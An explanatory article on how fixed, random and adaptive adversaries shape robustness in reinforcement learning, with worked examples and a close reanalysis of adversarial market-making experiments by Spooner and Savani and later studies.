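# Fixed, random and adaptive adversaries in reinforcement learning: how the choice of training opponents affects robustness

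## What does each kind of adversary ask of a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is a single run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting a little less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return over many episodes.

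A policy with a high return in training can still fail when conditions change. Robot controllers mostly learn in simulators, and every simulator gets some friction or delay wrong. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) give the example of an aircraft controller that has to work across different geometries, masses and weather without further training. They call this property robustness and distinguish it from resilience, the ability to recover by learning again after a change. One way to make an agent robust is to disturb it on purpose while it learns. The source of the disturbance is called an adversary, even if it is only a constant headwind or a random number generator.

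Adversaries differ in what they disturb. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates changes to what the agent perceives from changes to how the world responds. A false sensor reading doesn't change the true state, so it does harm only if it changes the agent's next action. A change in mass or friction alters the state itself and everything that follows. Tampering with an action between the policy and the motor also counts as a change to the world, because the same command now has a different effect. In games and network defence, the disturbance is an opponent's actions.

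The defence a policy needs depends on what the adversary disturbs. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that robustness to corrupted observations depends on how little the policy's output changes when its input shifts slightly. This steadiness does not guarantee robustness to altered physics, because that disturbance takes effect after the agent has chosen its action. Experiments support this distinction. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested many algorithms under the same disturbances. Among those that learn by interacting with an environment, one trained on randomised physics performed best under changed dynamics and delays, while one trained against an observation adversary performed best under disturbed observations and actions.

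Every adversary is also limited to an allowed range, which the literature calls an uncertainty set or a perturbation budget. This range can come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from records of how often an action in a given state led to each next state, and allows every probability within a margin of the observed frequency. The margin can vary with the number of observations. In robotics, the designer more often just chooses an interval. In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust control (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), the torso mass of one simulated humanoid can be anywhere from 0.1 to 16.

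### Three opponent distributions

The opponent distribution determines which settings within the allowed range the agent meets during training, and how often. Schott and colleagues write the general problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected return when disturbances come from a distribution that may depend on the policy. Fixed, random and adaptive adversaries are all special cases of this problem. Below, J(π, ω) is the expected return of policy π under setting ω.

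A fixed adversary puts all the weight on a single setting, ω₀, and training looks for

max over π of J(π, ω₀).

Ordinary training without disturbance is the case where ω₀ is the standard simulator. The formula includes only ω₀, so failing in other settings does not count against the policy.

A random adversary draws ω from a stated distribution p, without regard to how the agent is doing. The objective becomes

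max over π of E[J(π, ω)], with ω drawn from p.

Domain randomisation redraws a simulator's physical parameters during training. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, describe its goal as a policy that performs well on average across those parameters. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) observe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a policy can raise its average by giving up performance in one part of the range to gain more in another.

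An adaptive adversary is a second learner. In the usual set-up its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so its opponent distribution follows the policy around and shifts towards whatever currently hurts. With Ω for the allowed range, the objective is

max over π of min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω).

The agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the setting that is worst for that policy. A policy that solves this problem therefore has the highest guaranteed return over the whole range of settings.

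An invented example shows how much the three objectives can differ. Suppose a walking robot may face calm, moderate or harsh wind, and only three policies are available.

| Policy | Calm | Moderate | Harsh | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Balanced | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cautious | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Training in calm wind selects the fast policy. Uniform sampling selects the balanced one, with a mean of 5, and the worst-case objective selects the cautious one, with a minimum of 3.

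The policy selected in this example also depends on the fixed adversary's setting and the random adversary's sampling weights. With a fixed adversary, the balanced policy would have been selected under moderate wind and the cautious policy under harsh wind. A constant harsh wind is equivalent to an adaptive adversary here because harsh wind is the worst condition for all three policies. This equivalence no longer holds when different policies have different worst conditions. With random sampling, the cautious policy has the best average if harsh wind makes up more than half of the draws. The fast policy has the best average if calm wind makes up more than two thirds and the other two conditions share the rest equally.

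Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst stated share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%, so it lies between the overall average and the minimum. Vinitsky and colleagues describe it as a soft version of the worst-case objective and cite an earlier method, EPOpt, that optimises it instead of the average. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent definition in terms of an adversary. For a share λ, CVaR is the lowest expected return an adversary can force by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/λ. At λ = 1 the adversary cannot change any probabilities, so CVaR equals the mean. As λ shrinks, the adversary can move more weight onto the bad outcomes.

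With three equally likely winds, the adversary can put all the probability on harsh wind once the share λ is as low as one third, so the score is the policy's minimum return. At λ = 0.8, the balanced policy scores 4.25 and the cautious one 3.75. At λ = 0.5, the balanced policy scores 2.33 and the cautious one 3.33. The two tie at λ = 2/3. By choosing λ, a designer therefore decides how much average return to give up for better returns in bad conditions.

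### Best responses and equilibria

The adaptive case is a game, so terms from game theory apply. A best response is the strategy that does best against an unchanging opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. In the table above, the cautious policy and harsh wind form a Nash equilibrium, because no other policy does better against harsh wind and no other wind does more damage to the cautious policy.

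Many games have no equilibrium of that simple kind. Grand-Clément describes a small decision problem in which the agent chooses between two actions and the adversary chooses between two sets of transition probabilities. Under one set, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0; under the other, the payoffs are swapped. An agent that always takes the same action earns 0 against the adversary's best response, but one that chooses by flipping a fair coin earns ½ on average whatever the adversary does. The coin flip is an example of a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over strategies. In this problem's only equilibrium, both sides use mixed strategies.

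In zero-sum games such as these, where one side's loss is the other's gain, an equilibrium guarantees the agent a minimum expected return against any adversary in the allowed range, but not against adversaries outside it. The guarantee also requires training to find an equilibrium of the full game, and Vinitsky and colleagues argue that most earlier work did not look for one. Finding one generally means searching over distributions of policies for both sides, while the usual method trains one agent against one adversary.

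In one illustration, a robot walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the same side, the robot learns to lean against it and may fall when it stops. Choosing the force at random at each moment helps little, because the gusts cancel out over time. To prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side, the robot has to train on whole episodes of wind from each side.

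### Who picks the setting, and when

The wind example combines two design choices. The first is whether the designer, a random draw, or a learner picks the setting. The second is whether that setting lasts for a whole episode or only until the next time step. Chen and colleagues separate the two in their benchmark by listing how each disturbance arises and when it changes.

Random adversaries can change once per episode or at every step. According to Muratore and colleagues, most researchers redraw physical parameters once per episode, though without a rigorous theoretical reason. Redrawing them at every step would add a lot of variance and often cause problems in the simulator. For example, if stacked cubes change size mid-episode, they lose contact or overlap. Random pushes don't cause this problem, and some methods apply a new one at every step.

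Learned adversaries vary in the same way. RARL, a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues, trains an adversary that applies a force at each step, such as a push on the foot of a hopping robot. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3, which instead looks for the worst values of physical parameters that then stay constant.

The timing of the adversary's choice can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent plays the two-action game above repeatedly. If the adversary chooses only once, a policy with memory can flip a coin in the first round, see what happens, and take the right action in every later round. The best policy without memory flips a coin every round and collects half the available reward. If the adversary instead chooses again each round, the agent can't learn anything useful from past rounds, and Grand-Clément shows that flipping a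 coin every round is optimal. An agent therefore has a reason to learn to identify its surroundings when it trains against a per-episode adversary, but not when it trains against this per-step one.

Switching can also make the adversary stronger. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The adversary has two transition rules, one that sends every state to state 0 and one that sends every state to state 1. By alternating between them, it changes the state at every step and keeps the return at zero. If it always uses the same rule, or a constant mix of the two, the agent earns a positive return.

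Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson recall the well-known result that the per-episode and per-step problems have the same solution if the policy has no memory and the allowed range is rectangular, meaning that the disturbance in one state and action does not restrict the disturbance in any other. Physical parameters generally break the second condition, since a heavy torso is heavy in every state. Zouitine and colleagues accordingly describe the ranges in *RRLS* as non-rectangular. A designer who uses a per-step adversary for a quantity that stays constant in reality may be preparing the agent for sequences of events that cannot happen, and making it needlessly cautious.

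### Four ways to score the result

The same distinctions give three ways to measure a trained policy. Nominal performance is its return with no adversary present. Average performance is its mean return over the allowed range, under a stated weighting. Worst-case performance is its lowest return over the conditions considered. In the wind example, a different policy scores best on each measure, so calling one method "more robust" than another means little without naming the measure.

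The same reversal occurs in real experiments, where the method that looks better can depend on whether worst-case or average return is reported. Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation on simulated robots. For tasks with two uncertain parameters, they laid a grid of 100 settings over the allowed range, ran each policy 30 times at every setting, and reported both the lowest and the mean of the 100 results. On one such task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return, 4,130 against 1,640, but domain randomisation had the higher average return, 6,320 against 5,440.

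A worst case measured on a grid is only an estimate, because a worse setting may lie between the points. The exact worst case is, in general, impractical to compute. Grand-Clément proves that when the allowed range is unrestricted, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below a threshold can be NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and most experts doubt that one exists.

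Exploitability is the amount by which a newly trained adversary can lower a finished agent's return. Researchers measure it by freezing the agent and training a new adversary against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses this as its final test. The training score cannot replace this test because, as Vinitsky and colleagues note, a high return against the training adversary may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low return may only mean that the agent was weak.

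Exploitability can also mislead. The new adversary has to learn too, and if it learns badly, the agent looks safer than it is. Exploitability also measures only how much the agent loses, not how much it still earns. Starting from calm wind, an adversary can reduce what the fast policy earns by 15, the balanced policy by 8 and the cautious policy by 2. A policy that earned 1 in every wind would have an exploitability of zero but would still be worse than the cautious policy in all conditions.

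Training a policy to maximise its worst-case return does not guarantee a high one. Tanabe and colleagues also ran their own version of RARL, which has the same worst-case goal as M2TD3 but trains agent and adversary in turns. On the Ant task its worst-case return was −1,770, far below that of domain randomisation, which does not optimise the worst case. Domain randomisation also had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on six of the 19 tasks, although in four of those the gap was within the statistical error.

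## What happened when all three adversaries were compared on one task?

In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a simulated trader against a fixed, a random and an adaptive adversary, using the same learning algorithm each time. They concluded that training against the adaptive adversary "strictly dominates" the other two on the usual measures of trading performance. The agent trained this way earned almost as much as the others, with little more than half the variability. But a simple penalty for risk gives most of the same improvement without an adaptive adversary, and the task is simple enough to work out why.

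### Market making and its main risk

A market maker is a trader that always offers both to buy and to sell an asset. It offers to buy at a little below the market price, called the bid, and to sell at a little above it, called the ask. The gap between the two is the spread. A market maker that buys at 99.3 and sells at 100.7 has earned 1.4 without having to predict how the price will move.

But buyers and sellers don't always arrive in pairs. After several sellers in a row, the market maker holds a stock of the asset, called its inventory, and loses money if the price falls. After several buyers in a row, its inventory is negative, meaning it owes the asset, and it loses money if the price rises. This exposure to price changes is called inventory risk. Better-informed traders increase this risk because they tend to sell to the market maker just before the price drops.

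Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, proposed what has become a standard mathematical model of this problem. The market maker posts a bid and an ask for one unit each and can move them at any time at no cost. The further a quote lies from the market price, the more each trade earns and the less often a trade happens. Their price moves at random with no trend. Spooner and Savani's version includes a trend, and divides an episode into 200 steps. The price Z changes by

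Z(n+1) − Z(n) = bΔt + σW(n),

where b is the drift, or trend, Δt = 0.005 is the length of a step, σ = 2 is the volatility, and W(n) is random noise with mean zero and variance Δt. Orders reach the market maker's bid and ask at the rates

λ⁺ = A·exp(−kδ⁺) and λ⁻ = A·exp(−kδ⁻).

Here δ⁺ is the distance of the bid below the market price, δ⁻ is the distance of the ask above it, and A is the rate at which orders arrive in the market. The parameter k describes the depth of the order book, or how many competing offers lie near the market price. With a higher k, the chance of a trade falls faster as a quote moves away from the market price. With A = 140 and k = 1.5, a quote 0.7 from the market price has about a one in four chance of trading in each step.

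### The three training settings

The adversary represents the rest of the market and controls b, A and k. In the FIXED setting, these are always 0, 140 and 1.5, the values Avellaneda and Stoikov used in their simulations. In the RANDOM setting, b is drawn from [−5, 5], A from [105, 175] and k from [1.125, 1.875], independently and uniformly, at the start of each episode, and the values stay constant until it ends. The STRATEGIC adversary is the adaptive one and chooses values from the same ranges at every step. Spooner (2021) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Trading and Reinforcement Learning*, that the ranges are centred on the FIXED values and that he chose their widths by experimentation.

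The market maker observes only the time and its own inventory, not past prices, so it can't tell which drift it is facing. The STRATEGIC adversary also observes the time and the market maker's inventory. Spooner justifies this in the thesis by assuming an efficient market, in which other traders can work out the market maker's inventory from trading with it.

The reward at each step was the change in wealth, meaning cash plus the market value of the inventory. For some agents, the reward also included a penalty for holding inventory H, either ζH² at every step or ηH² once at the end. Spooner and Savani trained each agent for a million episodes, with the STRATEGIC adversary learning in parallel through a method they adapted from robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). They then ran each trained policy for 100,000 episodes under FIXED conditions.

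### The game in a single step

Spooner and Savani first analyse a game that lasts one step, which explains much of what happened in the full one. Take that step as the unit of time. If someone sells to the market maker, it pays Z − δ⁺ for a unit that will be worth Z + b on average when the step ends, so it gains δ⁺ + b. If someone buys from it, it receives Z + δ⁻ for a unit that will be worth Z + b, a gain of δ⁻ − b. The inventory it already holds gains bH. The expected payoff is therefore

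f = λ⁺(δ⁺ + b) + λ⁻(δ⁻ − b) + bH.

A wider bid earns more per trade but reduces the trading rate by a factor that depends on k. Differentiating gives

∂f/∂δ⁺ = λ⁺[1 − k(δ⁺ + b)],

which is zero at δ⁺ = 1/k − b. The same calculation for the ask gives δ⁻ = 1/k + b. When the price is likely to rise, the market maker should bid close to the market price and ask for more.

The solution printed in the paper has these signs reversed, with 1/k + b for the bid and 1/k − b for the ask. The error starts in the printed first derivative; the payoff and the second derivatives are correct. This affects the interpretation because a market maker that followed the printed formula would buy more aggressively as the price fell. Spooner's thesis uses the plus sign for the ask instead of the bid, which makes the payoff and solution agree. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and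 Xu, 2026) also prints the corrected signs.

For given quotes, the payoff is linear in the drift b, with slope λ⁺ − λ⁻ + H. The adversary minimizes the payoff, so it sets the drift to its minimum when the slope is positive and to its maximum when the slope is negative. If the slope is zero, the choice makes no difference. Spooner and Savani state a simpler rule, in which the adversary pushes the price down when the market maker owns the asset and up when it owes the asset. This is correct if the inventory H is larger in size than the difference between the two trading rates, λ⁺ − λ⁻. With the simulation's step length, the slope is proportional to H + (λ⁺ − λ⁻)Δt, and the second term can't exceed 0.875 in size as long as the bid is no higher than the market price and the ask is no lower. One unit of inventory is therefore enough to determine which end of its range the drift goes to.

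When the market maker holds no inventory, the paper gives an equilibrium for every possible drift, but with the corrected quotes the only equilibrium is at zero drift. If the drift were positive, the market maker would bid close to the current price and buy more often than it sold, and the adversary would then gain by lowering the drift.

The adversary's choice of A and k is simpler because it doesn't depend on the inventory. At the market maker's best quotes, a trade on either side earns 1/k on average, so the adversary does the most damage by preventing trades. It therefore picks the lowest A and the highest k.

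In the 200-step game, an adversary that controlled only the drift learned almost exactly the one-step rule, switching between the two ends of its range according to the sign of the inventory and ignoring the time. The market maker must have learned to shift its quotes by more than its own one-step solution does. A drift of 5 moves the price by 0.025 in a single step, so the one-step formula shifts a quote of 0.67 by 0.025, which is too little to keep the inventory small. A larger shift is worthwhile because a unit bought now may stay in the inventory for many steps.

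In Spooner's thesis, the market maker speculated early in training, filling its inventory to the limit on whichever side would profit from the current drift. Its quotes swung back and forth as it and the adaptive adversary reacted to each other. Around episode 75,000 it began to shift its quotes against its own inventory, which brought the inventory back towards zero and protected the market maker against drift in either direction.

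### Results without a risk penalty

The agents below had no inventory penalty in their reward. The figures after ± are standard deviations across test episodes.

| Training adversary | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio | Final inventory | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIXED | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 0.56 ± 7.55 | 1.42 |
| RANDOM | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 0.38 ± 7.14 | 1.36 |
| STRATEGIC, A only | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 2.45 ± 7.76 | 1.46 |
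| STRATEGIC, k only | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 0.52 ± 7.92 | 1.45 |
| STRATEGIC, b only | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 0.04 ± 2.14 | 1.43 |
| STRATEGIC, all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | −0.05 ± 1.94 | 1.44 |

The Sharpe ratio measures reward per unit of risk. The paper's formula divides mean wealth by its variance, but the values in its table are mean wealth divided by its standard deviation. For example, 67.0 / 12.0 is about 5.6, whereas dividing by the variance would give less than 0.5.

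The agent trained against the full STRATEGIC adversary had about 3% less average wealth than the FIXED agent, but the standard deviation was 44% lower. Its spread was almost the same, so the added stability didn't come from charging customers more. Its average wealth was also close to the upper limit for any policy under FIXED conditions, which is 2A/(ke), or about 68.7, where e ≈ 2.718.

Random training changed very little, even though the RANDOM adversary used the same range of drifts. Drift affects wealth only through the product of drift and inventory. The RANDOM adversary draws the drift without regard to the inventory, the market maker can't observe the drift, and the trading rates don't depend on it. The average effect over many episodes is therefore the average drift times the average inventory, which is zero because the average drift is zero. A large inventory makes returns more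 variable but doesn't lower them on average, so an agent that maximises average return has no reason to avoid it.

The STRATEGIC adversary removes this cancellation. If it always sets the drift to 5 against the inventory, the market maker loses an average of 0.025 per step for every unit it holds, whether the inventory is positive or negative. Large positions now lower the average return, so the agent learns to avoid them.

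Control over A or k has no such effect. An adversary that controls only A does best by choosing 105 every time, which amounts to training against a fixed adversary with a different constant. The market maker's best one-step quotes don't even depend on A. A constantly high k calls for quotes closer to the market price but, again, gives no reason to hold less inventory. (The one-step formula would put the spread of the k-only agent at 1.07. It was actually 1.45, so at least one of the two learners didn't reach the one-step solution.)

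Spooner and Savani conclude that the adversary's control must correlate with a source of variance, such as speculation on inventory, for robustness to mean useful caution about risk. The RANDOM result narrows this condition, because varying the drift was not enough by itself, even though drift is a source of variance. The gain came when the drift turned against whatever the agent was holding.

Giving the adversary control of all three parameters, rather than drift alone, raised the Sharpe ratio by another 0.27. Spooner and Savani suggest that the combination permits richer attacks, such as driving the inventory up and then reversing the drift at the peak. Random variation in testing is unlikely to explain the difference, since there were 100,000 test episodes, but variation between training runs is harder to rule out because the paper doesn't report it.

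### A penalty does most of the same work

The claim of dominance looks weaker once the agents trained with inventory penalties enter the comparison. These are their Sharpe ratios, again under FIXED test conditions, with the STRATEGIC adversary controlling all three parameters:

| Inventory penalty | FIXED | RANDOM | STRATEGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.57 | 5.65 | 9.78 |
| At the end, η = 0.01 | 6.00 | 6.69 | 9.69 |
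| At the end, η = 0.1 | 7.06 | 7.07 | 9.72 |
| At the end, η = 0.5 | 6.34 | 7.51 | 9.32 |
| At the end, η = 1 | 7.25 | 7.79 | 8.88 |
| Every step, ζ = 0.001 | 8.94 | 9.11 | 9.85 |
| Every step, ζ = 0.01 | 9.36 | 9.54 | 9.43 |

A per-step penalty of 0.01 raises the FIXED agent's Sharpe ratio from 5.57 to 9.36, which is 90% of the improvement that the STRATEGIC adversary achieved without a penalty. At the same penalty, the RANDOM agent beats the STRATEGIC one on both Sharpe ratio and average wealth (64.0 against 62.9). This contradicts Spooner and Savani's statement that the STRATEGIC agents with penalties outperformed their counterparts in all cases. Without a penalty, the FIXED agent had the highest average wealth.

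The similarity arises because the adversary and the penalty both make holding inventory costly. An adversary that always sets the drift to 5 against the inventory costs the agent an average of 0.025|H| per step, while the penalty costs 0.01H², and the two are equal at 2.5 units of inventory. The standard deviation of final inventory was 1.94 for the STRATEGIC agent without a penalty, between the FIXED agents' 1.45 at ζ = 0.01 and 2.97 at ζ = 0.001. In this game, the STRATEGIC adversary acts much like an inventory penalty proportional to the width of the drift range. Spooner chose the ranges by experiment, so adversarial training still involved some tuning of how cautious the agent should be.

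Adding an explicit penalty to STRATEGIC training brought little further benefit, and at η = 1 it lowered the Sharpe ratio by almost one point. Spooner and Savani suspect that the penalty gives the adversary more power and pushes the market maker towards not trading at all.

Earlier work reached a similar strategy with no learning. Avellaneda and Stoikov derived a formula for a risk-averse market maker that centres its quotes on

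Z − Hγσ²(T − t),

where γ is its aversion to risk and T − t is the time left. It lowers both quotes when it owns the asset, and lowers them further when more time remains for the price to move. At γ = 0.1, with the same A, k, volatility and step length, this formula earned 65.0 ± 6.6 over 1,000 simulations. Quotes with the same average spread, but always centred on the market price, earned 68.4 ± 12.7. Those two results are very close to the STRATEGIC and FIXED agents' 65.1 ± 6.7 and 67.0 ± 12.0. Cartea, Donnelly and Jaimungal (2017), in *Algorithmic Trading with Model Uncertainty*, also found that market makers who allow for errors in their model of prices and order arrivals adjust their quotes to reduce inventory risk, and that this raises the Sharpe ratio.

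The adversary still has one advantage over a penalty, because setting a penalty requires already knowing that inventory is the problem. *Robust Trading via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of an earlier talk by Spooner, makes this distinction, describing changes to the reward as effective when prior knowledge of the domain is available. With an adversary, the designer specifies how far market conditions might move, and the agent learns that a large inventory is dangerous. This advantage is smaller in market making, where researchers have studied inventory risk for decades, than it would be in an unfamiliar task.

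### How far the robustness evidence goes

Both tables come from FIXED test conditions, so they show nominal performance and its variability, but not how the agents perform when the market changes. To test that, Spooner and Savani ran the FIXED and RANDOM agents under RANDOM conditions. Average wealth didn't change for the FIXED agents, but the variance rose by 98.1% across all penalty settings. For the RANDOM agents, the variance rose by 86.0%, so training on the test distribution had removed only a small part of the sensitivity.

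These percentages may refer to the standard deviation rather than the variance. Spooner's thesis adds that such changes would halve the Sharpe ratio, which is what a 98.1% rise in standard deviation would do. The same rise in variance would lower the tabulated ratio by only 29%. This reading also fits the model better. Income is proportional to A and falls as k rises, and the random draws of those two parameters alone should more than double the variance of the FIXED agent's wealth when it has no penalty. Controlling inventory can't remove this variation, so the STRATEGIC agent must face it too.

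Spooner and Savani report that the STRATEGIC agents also did better under RANDOM and STRATEGIC test conditions, but they give no figures. A rough calculation suggests that they are right about hostile drift. If the FIXED agent's inventory builds up like a random walk to its final spread of 7.55, it averages about four units in either direction over an episode. A drift of 5 that always opposed it would reduce the agent's average wealth by about 20, to around 47. The STRATEGIC agent holds about one and a half units on average, so it would lose about 8 and end with around 57. It would therefore earn about 10 more than the FIXED agent in a hostile market, compared with about 2 less in a calm one.

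They also checked for an approximate Nash equilibrium by freezing each side in turn and training the other against it. Neither side moved away from its policy. This is evidence that the market maker had no weakness its training opponent could easily find, though they don't measure how exploitable it remained.

The effect of adversarial training on nominal wealth is less certain than the table suggests. Spooner's thesis repeats the experiment's description and reports nearly identical spreads and final inventories, but quite different wealth: 49.9 ± 15.3 for FIXED, 49.6 ± 14.9 for RANDOM and 61.6 ± 6.6 for STRATEGIC, all without penalties. The thesis doesn't explain the change. On these figures, adversarial training raises average wealth by 23% instead of lowering it by 3%. The paper's numbers fit the model better, since symmetric quotes with a spread of 1.42 should earn about 68.5 when there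 is no drift. The Sharpe ratios show much the same pattern in both versions. In the thesis they are 3.26, 3.33 and 9.30 without penalties, and a per-step penalty of 0.01 raises the FIXED agent's ratio to 9.02.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) independently rebuilt the experiment in *Robust Market Making*, with new code and a different learning algorithm, and also found that adversarial training improved the Sharpe ratio. They finished training the adversary before training the market maker against it, so the benefit doesn't seem to require both agents to keep adapting to each other. An adversary that has stopped learning can be enough if it responds to the market maker's inventory, as we would expect from the comparison with a penalty.

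Spooner and Savani's design can't show how much of the gain comes from having an adversary that learns, because the RANDOM adversary chooses once per episode and ignores the inventory, while the STRATEGIC one chooses at every step and sees it. Redrawing a random drift at every step wouldn't help by itself, because the draws would still average zero. Learning might not help by itself either. If an adaptive adversary had to pick one drift per episode, before the market maker held anything, and the market maker was equally likely to end up with positive or negative inventory, any drift would help the market maker about as often as it hurt. The STRATEGIC adversary could do better because it reversed the drift whenever the inventory changed sign, up to 200 times an episode. Real prices may not turn so quickly or so precisely against one trader. In their later version of the experiment, Yang and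 Xu had both adversaries choose once per episode.

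## Does the adaptive adversary still win when the task is harder?

Spooner and Savani's simulated market left out two features of real trading: orders tend to arrive in bursts, and trades move the price. In September 2026, Yang and Xu added both and tested their agents in 19 markets. The original adaptive method had a better average over the worst 10% of outcomes than random training in nine markets and a worse one in ten. The added difficulty doesn't seem to explain the losses, because five of them came in markets with neither new feature.

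### Bursts of orders and prices that react

In the earlier model, orders arrive independently, so a trade reveals nothing about when the next one will come. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Yang and Xu apply this to each side of the market separately, updating the arrival rate λ at every step by

λ(n+1) = λ(n) + κ(A − λ(n))Δt + γΔN(n).

Here ΔN is 1 if the market maker has just traded on that side and 0 otherwise, γ is the jump in the rate after a trade, and κ is the speed at which the rate returns to its baseline A. With A = 140, γ = 40 and κ = 60, one trade lifts the rate from 140 to 180, and about half of the increase has decayed two steps later.

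Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2024), in *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility*, had already tried clustering without price impact, using an adversary that chose new values at every step. For an agent that always quotes both prices, adaptive training gave the highest Sharpe ratio, random training the second highest and fixed training the lowest under all seven reward settings. But they tested every agent only in the fixed market. The adaptively trained agent also earned more on average there than the agent trained in that market (3.86 against 2.19 with no inventory penalty). An agent fully trained in the fixed market should have the highest average there, so some of the gap may come from incomplete training.

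Yang and Xu's second addition is price impact. The price falls by ξ for every unit the market maker buys and rises by ξ for every unit it sells, so the market maker tends to buy just before a fall and sell just before a rise. In their one-step solution, it compensates by moving both quotes a further ξ away from the market price.

Their payoff formula omits the effect of the price move on inventory the market maker already holds. With that term included, the best distances from the market price are

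δ⁺ = 1/k − b + ξ(1 + H) for the bid and δ⁻ = 1/k + b + ξ(1 − H) for the ask.

A market maker that owns the asset (H > 0) should therefore lower both quotes, so price impact is a reason to keep inventory small even without an adversary. The omission affects only the theory, since the simulation uses the full price rule.

### Four agents, 19 markets

Yang and Xu trained four agents:

- The fixed agent trained in the standard market, with no drift, clustering or price impact.
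- The random agent met new values of all six parameters (b, A, k, κ, γ and ξ) in each episode. The draws came from bell-shaped distributions centred on the standard market and cut off at the ends of the allowed range, so extreme values were less common than mild ones.
- The original adaptive agent faced an adversary that controlled only drift, order arrivals and depth, as in the 2020 study.
- The extended adaptive agent faced an adversary that controlled all six parameters. It also had a different kind of memory.

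Both adversaries chose once per episode, whereas Spooner and Savani's chose at every step. All four agents observed their own inventory and the time over the last 40 steps, but no prices. Three received this history as one flat list. The extended agent used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes observations in order and keeps a running summary.

The 19 test markets included the standard one and markets with rising or falling prices, sparse or dense order flow, clustering alone, impact alone, and several extreme combinations. Yang and Xu's main score was CVaR at 10%, which measures how an agent fares with bad luck in a given market. They computed it separately for each market and averaged it over five training runs. The lowest score across the markets shows how the agent fares in the worst market tested.

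| Training | Lowest CVaR | Mean CVaR | Highest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −5.1 | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Random | −1.8 | 10.4 | 24.0 |
| Original adaptive | 1.0 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Extended adaptive | 7.1 | 17.6 | 31.8 |

Random and original adaptive training had almost equal mean results, but with adaptive training the worst result was 2.8 higher and the best was 5.4 lower. The original adaptive agent won in nine markets and lost in ten, but this count is fragile, because two of the losses were by 0.1 or less and, by Sharpe ratio, the agent won in 12 of the 19 markets.

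### Why the adaptive agent lost where it did

Yang and Xu sort nine of the ten losses into three groups. The first covers markets dominated by clustering, where they argue that a flat list of observations makes it hard to tell whether a burst is beginning or fading. The second combines strong drift with frequent trading, so inventory builds up quickly and the drift then makes it more expensive. The third is defined by liquidity, meaning how readily trades happen, and includes the standard market. They attribute the losses in this third group to the adversary, which tends to concentrate on a few bad regimes, while random sampling covers liquidity more evenly and gives smoother training signals.

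That last explanation is plausible, but they don't report which regimes the adversary chose. One test market is a counterexample to the first two. It had dense order flow, strong clustering and the maximum upward drift, which should have been especially hard for the original adaptive agent, but that agent scored 18.2 there, against 13.7 for the random agent.

The direction of the drift fits the results better. The original adaptive agent won in all six markets with rising prices and lost in all five with falling prices. These are the mean CVaRs by direction, with the average inventory at the end of an episode:

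| Training | Rising (6 markets) | No drift (8) | Falling (5) | Final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −1.8 | 4.3 | 12.0 | −1.3 |
| Random | 2.8 | 9.9 | 20.2 | −1.5 |
| Original adaptive | 7.0 | 9.9 | 15.9 | −0.5 |
| Extended adaptive | 15.2 | 16.5 | 22.4 | −0.2 |

All four agents tended to owe the asset, so falling prices helped them. The random agent owed the most. Its average wealth was 15.3 when upward drift was the only change to the standard market, and 27.3 when downward drift was the only change. The drift moves the price by 5 over an episode in either direction, so the agent must have owed about 1.2 units on average. The same calculation gives about half a unit for the original adaptive agent.

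This position accounts for most of the gap between the two agents in both their lowest and highest scores. Both agents had their lowest score in the same market, with sparse orders and rising prices. With equally sparse orders but no price drift, they scored 4.0 and 3.9. The random agent's highest score came with dense orders and falling prices, where it led by 5.6. Without the drift, its lead was 0.6.

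As in the 2020 study, random drifts cancel out on average, so only the adaptive adversary gives an agent much reason to correct a standing position. A smaller position limits the loss whichever way the price moves, so the better worst-case result is a real benefit of adaptive training. The number of wins, however, depends on how many rising and falling markets the test includes. The model doesn't favour owing the asset over owning it, so if the agent trained on random drifts had leaned the other way, it would probably have won in the rising markets instead.

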